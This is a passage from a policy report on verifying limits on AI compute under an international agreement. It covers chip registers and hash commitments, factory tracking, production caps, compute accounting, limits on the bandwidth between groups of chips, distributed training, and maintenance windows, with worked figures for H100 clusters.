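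Inspectors can also start from the racks and pick a chip, and the operator then has to reveal that chip's entry. If it can't, the chip was not on the list. The operator can include the running total of capacity in each hash, so that inspectors can check part of the addition each time it reveals an entry, though this discloses a few subtotals.

Commitments prevent an operator from changing its register later, but the register may have been false from the start, so inspectors still have to find the chips. The verifier also cannot search a register it has not seen. To find a serial number that appears at two sites, it would need both sites to hash their serial numbers with the same secret string, and anyone who knew that string could work out the serial numbers by guessing. A trusted computer that both parties had examined could compare the full lists and report only the duplicates, but the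 parties would have to agree on the machine.

Commitments are less useful for refresh plans, because the verifier wants forecasts mainly to schedule its visits and can't do that from a hash. An operator could still send a hash of its 12-month forecast and reveal each month's part when it fell due, which would prove that a delivery had been planned long before. It would be more useful for the operator to disclose the next three months and send a hash of the rest. Hash functions and Merkle trees are already widely used, so the remaining work is to agree on a format for the entries and test it at a few willing sites.

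#### Military sites

Some governments would probably refuse to open military data centers to inspection. If an agreement exempted these sites, an operator could send old chips there after each refresh, and the verifier would lose track of them once they arrived.

Managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for sensitive places, is a partial answer. The inspected state may cover equipment and restrict where inspectors go, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to resolve their concerns by other means. At a military data center, inspectors could stay at the gate, as they did at Votkinsk, and count the chips that went in and out. They would learn the site's approximate capacity but nothing about its work. If a state kept even that number secret, the others could not verify its total.

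## Alternatives to a baseline for each site

Every method described so far starts with a declared building and tracks changes inside it. A verifier would have less to track if it could follow each chip from the factory, check what the chips compute, limit how they connect, or restrict when technicians may replace them. Each approach makes some kinds of turnover harmless but still depends on some information about the site.

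### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should track AI chips rather than data centers, partly because a state could hide the buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and an estimated 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Inspecting data centers would also waste effort, because by a 2024 estimate more than 80 percent of their electricity went to work other than AI. Some also run classified government networks. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

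*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking chips through a central registry. Manufacturers would register every high-performance chip when they make it, and the registry would then record its owner, location, transfers and declared purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing, which would give each company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers and record sales promptly.

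The registry then records turnover as transfers of custody. When an operator replaces a failed H100, the supplier hands over a new chip, the operator returns the dead one, and the registry updates two entries. Nobody has to compare the rack with last year's record. Moving a chip between racks doesn't change its owner, so it needs no update unless the registry also records positions. A refresh of 10,000 chips requires 20,000 updates, but each involves a second party that keeps its own records.

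*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes random audits, from the factories to the data centers, instead of checks on every chip. It argues that a frontier training run needs so many chips that random audits would probably find evidence of diversion. This is true of large diversions. In a world registry of 15 million chips, about 450 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100,000 diverted chips. But 390 chips would be enough to complete, within a month, a training run that Scher and colleagues' limits forbid, and auditors would need about 115,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one of them.

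Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft describes the most complete version of supply-chain monitoring. The technical body would monitor the production of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each finished chip until it was installed in a declared facility. Any factory the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

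Factory tracking would not end the need for site registers. After a day or so in transit, a chip may spend five years in a rack, where only a count at the site can show that it is still there. Tracking also misses every chip that left the factory before tracking began. The draft gives states 120 days to find and list these older chips in clusters above its threshold, using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with people who build data centers.

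States would have to account for about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If they missed 1 percent, 150,000 would stay outside the system, enough for about 380 groups that could each finish a forbidden run in a month. Smuggled chips alone could exceed 150,000 H100-equivalents.

### Capping production

Factory monitoring would also help the parties enforce the draft's yearly production cap, which the Executive Council could set to allow for replacement and modest expansion. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent a state from building up factories and stocks, then leaving the agreement and quickly training a dangerous model.

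A cap could make growth at individual sites less worrying, because growth at one site would then mostly mean less capacity at others. But to set the cap, the council would have to know how fast operators retire old chips. Suppose the world has 15 million H100-equivalents and the council assumes that chips last three years, so it allows 5 million H100-equivalents of new chips a year. If operators kept their chips for six years, they would retire only 2.5 million a year, and world capacity would grow by 17 percent in the first year.

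Tying production to certified destruction would avoid this guess:

Pₜ = Dₜ₋₁ + g · Cₜ₋₁.

P is the capacity that factories may produce in year t, D is the capacity that inspectors saw destroyed in year t − 1, C is the world total at the end of year t − 1, and g is the agreed growth rate. With 2.5 million destroyed and growth of 2 percent, factories would be allowed to make 2.8 million. Upgrading to faster chips would use more of the allowance than replacing failed chips with the same model.

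Even so, the cap would not show where the chips are. One state could gather a large share of them in a single cluster while the world total stayed within the limit. The economic cost would also be high, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

### Accounting for what the chips do

If an agreement limits training runs, a verifier could check how operators use their chips. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates how much computing a site has done and checks whether the operator's declared jobs account for nearly all of it. If they do, the operator cannot have carried out a large secret run on those chips.

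In the simplest version, the verifier counts the hours for which each chip was active and subtracts the hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful calculations for the model. Baker and colleagues warn that it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, hardware and software. They suggest that the verifier assume a high value, because an operator that ran its jobs more efficiently than assumed could hide other work in the time it saved.

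The number of active chips enters this calculation directly, and the chip model determines the peak. Suppose that a site's register lists 10,000 H100s, all running for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. Each H100 can perform about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in 8-bit arithmetic, and the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization. The operator declares jobs totalling 2.52 × 10²⁵ operations, so

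2.52 × 10²⁵ / (7.2 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 7 million chip-hours.

The remaining 200,000 chip-hours would be enough for 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴. The verifier could conclude that the site had not carried out a forbidden run that month.

An outdated register can make that conclusion wrong. The table shows what happens if the verifier takes the number and model of the chips from the register.

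| What is in the building | Unexplained chip-hours, by the register | Computing the operator could really have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, as listed | 200,000 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 500 more H100s than listed | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 of the listed H100s replaced with chips twice as fast | 200,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 500 fewer H100s than listed, with less declared work to match | 560,000 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

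In the last case, an honest operator that recorded removals late would appear to have had enough spare computing for two forbidden runs. The unrecorded refresh is the most dangerous case because it hides more computing than 500 extra chips would, even though the chip count is correct.

The verifier can rely less on the register by taking its own measurements of activity. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the equipment that supplies power to each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The meters would reveal extra servers on the circuits they cover but would not reliably identify the chip model. Inspectors or attestation could do that.

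Other versions also depend on the chip model. A verifier could estimate the number of operations from power use, but would need to know each model's energy efficiency. It could also compare a job's pattern of power use or network traffic with an expected pattern, but would need a new reference pattern after each hardware refresh.

Errors in the assumed utilization can be larger than errors in the register. If an honest operator achieved 40 percent instead of the assumed 50, a fifth of its chip-hours would be unexplained. That is 1.44 million chip-hours, equal to 2,000 chips running for a month. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save money, but they warn that considerable uncertainty may remain.

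The error a verifier can accept also depends on the size of the limit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1 percent of capacity would amount to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, more than twice the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the operator would have to use all its chips for nearly four months to exceed it, so the verifier could accept much larger errors. Under a cap on hardware, the verifier would not need compute accounting. Baker and colleagues note that it would then need only declarations of computing capacity and a way to rule out large undeclared clusters.

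### Limiting the connections between chips

Training a model on thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group would keep their fast links, which often exceed 400 gigabits per second, while each group's link to the outside would carry only about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors could check the network equipment through visits and cameras without seeing the operator's code, data or models. Article VII of the draft agreement would let the technical body impose such limits.

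The idea works because training a model takes far more communication than running a finished one. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, each group calculates how every parameter should change and shares these corrections, called gradients, with the other groups. A group running a finished model only has to receive and send text, which the model handles in short pieces called tokens.

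Scher and Thiergart estimate both loads for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. Each gradient takes two bytes, and each training step lasts about 6.2 seconds, so a group would have to send and receive

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes / 6.2 s ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.

A group running the finished model would need about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less than a group training it. Scher and Thiergart then assume better training methods, in which groups exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Training would still need about 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would therefore slow training about a hundredfold while leaving enough capacity for the finished model's text.

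An operator would gain little for training by adding groups under this limit. Scher and Thiergart consider a violator that spreads the layers of one large model across 128 groups, or 16,384 chips. They calculate that the groups could process about 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million during Llama's training. So inspectors could tolerate some error in the number of groups, and most repairs inside a group would not matter.

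Hardware refresh is harder to ignore because newer chips make each group faster. A group of 128 H100s with no outside connection would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days, and chips three times as fast would take 30. Limiting groups to this size could prevent a run as large as Llama's, which would take one group more than nine years, but not a run just above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Negotiators would have to define group size in H100-equivalents and reduce the number of chips per group as chips improved. Smaller groups would make it less efficient to run large models.

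The limit would inconvenience honest operators too. Loading the Llama model into a group would take about 75 days at 1 megabit per second, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch to allow fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to check how operators used those periods. The limit could also prevent groups from generating images or video, and each group might need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart still rate the method highly feasible and think engineers could have it ready in under two years.

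#### Training over slow links

The limit would last only if training across slow links remains inefficient, and recent results are not encouraging. Ansari cites a 2025 review by Kryś and colleagues, who found that startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. They considered it unclear whether such methods could keep up with the largest models.

By 2026, another project had trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, in this way. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) reports that the model matched the quality of an older Meta model of similar size. Its chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, and its developers compressed the exchanged data about 146-fold with negligible loss. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half of Scher and colleagues' limit and about one-eightieth of what Meta used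 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Rahman also simulated larger runs. He estimates that training over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as training in one cluster, and concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit using sites too small for any registration rule to cover. He is a researcher at MIRI, which published the draft agreement. His efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many copies, so the cost of the largest runs is uncertain, though the smaller runs require much less extrapolation.

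He thinks bandwidth caps would probably be ineffective, but he is writing about the internet connections of hidden sites, where nobody could enforce a cap. Inspectors could enforce one between groups in a declared hall, and his results suggest that it would hurt a violator. When he cut the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second, the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP rose about ninetyfold, although his sites were smaller than Scher and Thiergart's groups. Better training methods could still weaken the cap, so negotiators would have to be able to tighten it.

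Rahman is more optimistic about chip registries. Training across many sites wastes computing power, so a violator needs more chips than it would in one cluster. A registry that covers most chips makes those chips harder to obtain.

### Restricting change

An agreement could also reduce the number of changes by allowing work on AI chips only during agreed windows, perhaps one or two days a month. Scher and colleagues' draft does not include such windows, so these figures only illustrate the tradeoff.

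If a site with 100,000 chips replaced them at Titan's rate of 25 a day, but only during monthly windows, a failed chip would wait about 15 days on average, and about 375 would be waiting at any time. If each kept an eight-chip server out of use, up to 3,000 chips, or 3 percent of the site, would be idle. Weekly windows would cut this to about 700 chips. If the site replaced half a percent of its chips a year, monthly windows would leave only about 160 idle. Many operators could cover these losses with installed spares, but they would have to buy more of them.

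In return, seals would become useful on ordinary racks, which technicians otherwise open too often. Technicians at a site with 3,125 racks might open racks about 520 times a month. If they did all this work in one window, they would break the seals on about 480 racks and leave about 2,650 intact. Inspectors could watch, reseal the opened racks and treat any seal broken before the next window as a serious matter.

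A refresh takes weeks, so one hall would need a longer window while the others remained sealed. The operator could leave the new chips switched off until inspectors had checked them. A broader version of this rule in the draft requires the operator to power off hardware when the technical body cannot obtain enough assurance that it is not in prohibited use. Inspectors or other approved methods must then continually confirm that it stays off.

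Late paperwork is much less dangerous when the chips are powered off, because they cannot train anything while inspectors sort out the entries. Power meters could confirm that a hall was off, but only a count or a seal would show that nobody had removed chips from it.

The cost depends mainly on the delay. At Rahman's price of $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million. If they last five years, each week of waiting wastes about $1 million of their value, not counting servers, buildings or lost business. Four inspectors could count all 10,000 in about a week at one minute per chip. One person could check a sample of 300 in about five hours, so inspectors could let the hall start after checking the sample and finish the count later.

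Switching off a whole site is much more expensive. Baker and colleagues suggest it only for extreme cases, while a verifier investigates a suspected violation. At the same prices, pausing a site with 100,000 H100s would waste about $10 million a week. Routine mismatches could not justify that cost, and a pause would not show where missing chips had gone.

### What each approach needs from a register

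| Approach | Turnover that it makes easier to handle | Information it still needs from the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking from the factory | Repair and refresh, if both sides record them | Serial numbers, arrivals and removals | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Production cap | Refresh, as far as the world total is concerned | Capacity that inspectors have seen destroyed | Does not limit any one site |
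| Compute accounting | Moves within the site and most recabling | Number, model and active hours of the chips in use | Uncertain utilization |
| Limits on connections | Added groups and most repairs | Size and chip model of each group, and its outside links | Better training over slow links |
| Change windows | Repair, which happens on known dates | A full count at the start, then the changes made in each window | Idle servers |
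| New chips powered off | Refresh and expansion | A check before the chips start work | Delay |

Tracking from the factory requires the most detailed register, because each entry has to match one chip. Compute accounting does not need serial numbers, but the number and model of active chips must be correct for the whole period, including the weeks of a refresh, so an end-of-year count would not be enough.

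Limits on connections require the least information about chips. An inspector who knew the size of each group, the chip model and the cabling could ignore most of the register. But an operator could remove old chips during a refresh without changing anything the inspector checked, so the verifier would still need those chips' serial numbers and destinations.
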